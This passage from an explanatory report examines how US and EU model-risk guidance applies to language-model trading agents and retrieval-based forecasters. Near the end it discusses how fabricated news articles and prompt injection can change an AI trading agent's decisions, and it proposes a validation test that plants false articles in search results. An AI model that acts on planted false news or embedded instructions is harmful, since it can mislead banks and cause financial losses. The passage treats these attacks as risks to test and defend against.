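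The number 400 shouldn't be applied to real markets. If 400 retail accounts each sold $16,000 of a large company's shares, the total would be $6.4 million, which such a stock could easily absorb. The simulation also had every agent sell everything in one order, within a single decision cycle. More usefully, the simulation showed that limits outside the model worked even though every agent treated the headline as true.

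A checklist like this makes missing safeguards easy to find, but it can't measure how well the existing ones work. The ratings also depend on judgement. When the researchers had a language model rate the same papers, its ratings differed from the human ones 53% of the time.

### What US supervisors ask of models

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7 in April 2011. It was the main US text on testing banks' models until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced it. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the same guidance.

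The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines model risk as the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. It lists input quality among the factors that determine a model's risk. Its suggested tests include critically assessing the quality and relevance of the data and trying the model on data and periods that its developers did not use.

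Validation has two main parts. A review of conceptual soundness examines the model's design, assumptions and choice of data, and outcomes analysis compares its output with what later happened. Validation normally comes before first use. A bank that needs the model sooner should consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. The people who challenge the model need relevant expertise, enough independence to be objective, and the influence to get changes made. They don't have to belong to a separate department, because the agencies consider the rigour of the review more important than the reviewers' place in the organisation.

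Monitoring continues after approval to check whether the model still performs as expected when markets, data or the bank's activities change. The consultancy Protiviti (2026) compares the two texts and notes that the new one drops the annual review of each model. The same principles apply to data and models bought from vendors, even when the vendors keep their code and data secret.

The agencies also want banks to consider risks that several models share, for instance because they use the same data. If a bank's sentiment model, return forecaster and risk system all use the same news feed, one false news story can mislead all three, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

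The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) is guidance. It states that it sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. A footnote in the full text adds that supervisors may still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or unsafe or unsound practices. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

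### Generative models are outside the guidance

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. They leave each bank to choose suitable controls through its general risk management.

The exclusion has an odd effect on the trading system of Rizvani and colleagues. FinBERT only assigns labels, so a bank using it would probably fall within the guidance. If the bank replaced FinBERT with GPT-5 to score the same headlines for the same trades, the new model would fall outside, although it would have the same job and the same potential to cause losses. (The text does not define "generative", so there will be borderline cases.)

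In April the agencies announced plans for a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The request was still planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). Such a request asks the public for comments and creates no duties.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduced a framework for bank examiners. The OCC uses "super intelligence" for technologies previously called artificial intelligence, so the term doesn't imply that a system is smarter than people. The framework has 16 components, including data governance, testing, performance monitoring and vendor risk, and it covers banks' market activities.

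Under the OCC's supervisory framework, controls should depend more on the possible consequences of a failure than on how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can initiate transactions may need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers. The lowest-risk tier is for tools under human control with no exposed customer or financial data, and the highest is for systems that have significant autonomy and can affect customers or finances. A trading agent that places its own orders would presumably belong near the top, while the same model writing forecasts for an analyst would rank lower.

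The framework creates no new requirements. Mayer Brown, a law firm, notes in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that it mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. Banks can still use it to see what examiners might ask about. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists records detailed enough to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions, and procedures for suspending a system or reversing harmful actions. Many banks may not be ready for such questions. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches or failure-reporting protocols for AI models.

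Two of the framework's topics, prompt injection and provenance, could falsely reassure a bank about fabricated news. Jones Day mentions defences against prompt injection, but a bank that tested only for embedded instructions would miss invented information, which changed more than four times as many decisions in the earlier test on a trading agent. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists provenance among the factors that examiners may consider. Here it means the origin of the AI system, such as whether the bank built or bought it, not the origin of a news item.

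### Binding rules apply mainly to orders

European Union law sets binding rules for automated trading, regardless of the technology used. Since January 2018, investment firms that trade by algorithm have had to test their systems, block orders above preset limits on value and volume, and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Wang and Saxena could not find limits of this kind in the published code. In the United States, a narrower binding rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset financial limits.

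The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) also issued a statement on AI in May 2024, explaining how existing investor-protection law applies when firms use AI in services for retail customers. Unlike SR 26-2, the statement covers generative tools, including public chatbots that employees use without approval. ESMA expects firms to use relevant, sufficient and representative input data, but a false article can be extremely relevant and therefore appear at the top of search results.

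| Text | Status | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (2011) | Replaced in April 2026 | Not specifically addressed |
| SR 26-2 (April 2026) | Guidance | Excluded |
| OCC examiner framework (November 2026) | Aid for examiners, no new requirements | Main subject |
| US request for information on AI in banks | Announced in April 2026 | Included |
| EU rules on algorithmic trading (2018) | Binding | Covered when it places orders automatically |
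| European statement on AI in retail investment services (2024) | Guidance on binding law | Included |

US agencies have also proposed guidance on vendors and other third parties, which matters to banks that buy news and models from outside suppliers. Comments were due by 16 November 2026, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*. The guidance would not be enforceable even in its final version.

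Many of the firms most likely to trade on a language model's forecasts are hedge funds, asset managers and retail brokers. They have different regulators from banks, so neither SR 26-2 nor the OCC's framework applies to them directly.

### Validating a retrieval-based forecaster

Suppose a bank uses a retrieval-based forecaster to predict the five-day returns of 200 stocks every week. It buys both the language model and the web search from vendors. SR 26-2 excludes the system, but the bank decides to follow the guidance's principles.

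The validator first records how many searches the system makes, how many copies of the model forecast each return, and how the system combines the results. They then compare the system with a simple statistical method and with a version of it without the language model. If these do equally well, the bank can avoid the risk of false news by not using the language model.

Outcomes analysis takes much longer than a bank might expect. It needs the roughly 2,200 independent forecasts calculated earlier to distinguish an accuracy of 53% from a coin toss, all for dates after the model's training ended. The bank makes 200 forecasts a week, but with the same correlation of 0.1 as in the earlier example, each week is worth only:

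200 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 9.6 independent forecasts

The test would then take about 230 weeks, or more than four years. The vendor will probably have replaced the model several times by then, and each replacement may forecast differently. The validator can at least detect such changes by storing a set of questions with their search results and rerunning them every week. If the answers change by more than they do in ordinary reruns, the bank should treat the system as a new model.

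To assess data quality, the validator checks whether articles are complete, correctly dated, about the right company and delivered on time. The fabricated Disney article would pass all these checks. Monitoring the system's average accuracy could also miss it, as the earlier experiment showed.

The main gap is therefore in the data-quality requirement. The Federal Reserve text covers the quality and relevance of inputs but doesn't mention deliberately falsified ones. A careful validator could interpret "quality" to include authenticity, and the call for independent challenge gives them a reason to do so. But a bank could follow the guidance conscientiously without ever testing its model with a false article.

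The validator could fill this gap with the test suggested earlier, which adds fabricated articles to search results on the bank's own computers. The test would need only about 100 independent forecasts that initially contradict the false articles to estimate the reversal rate to within ten percentage points. The validator would compare this rate with the rate in ordinary re-runs, then repeat the test with the bank's news filter switched on and report how much genuine news the filter removes at a fixed setting.

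The guidance sets no threshold, so the bank would still have to decide what reversal rate it can accept. A rate of 30% might be tolerable for forecasts that an analyst checks against other sources before anyone trades. If the forecasts go straight to a program that places orders, even 10% could be too high unless the program limits the size of each position.
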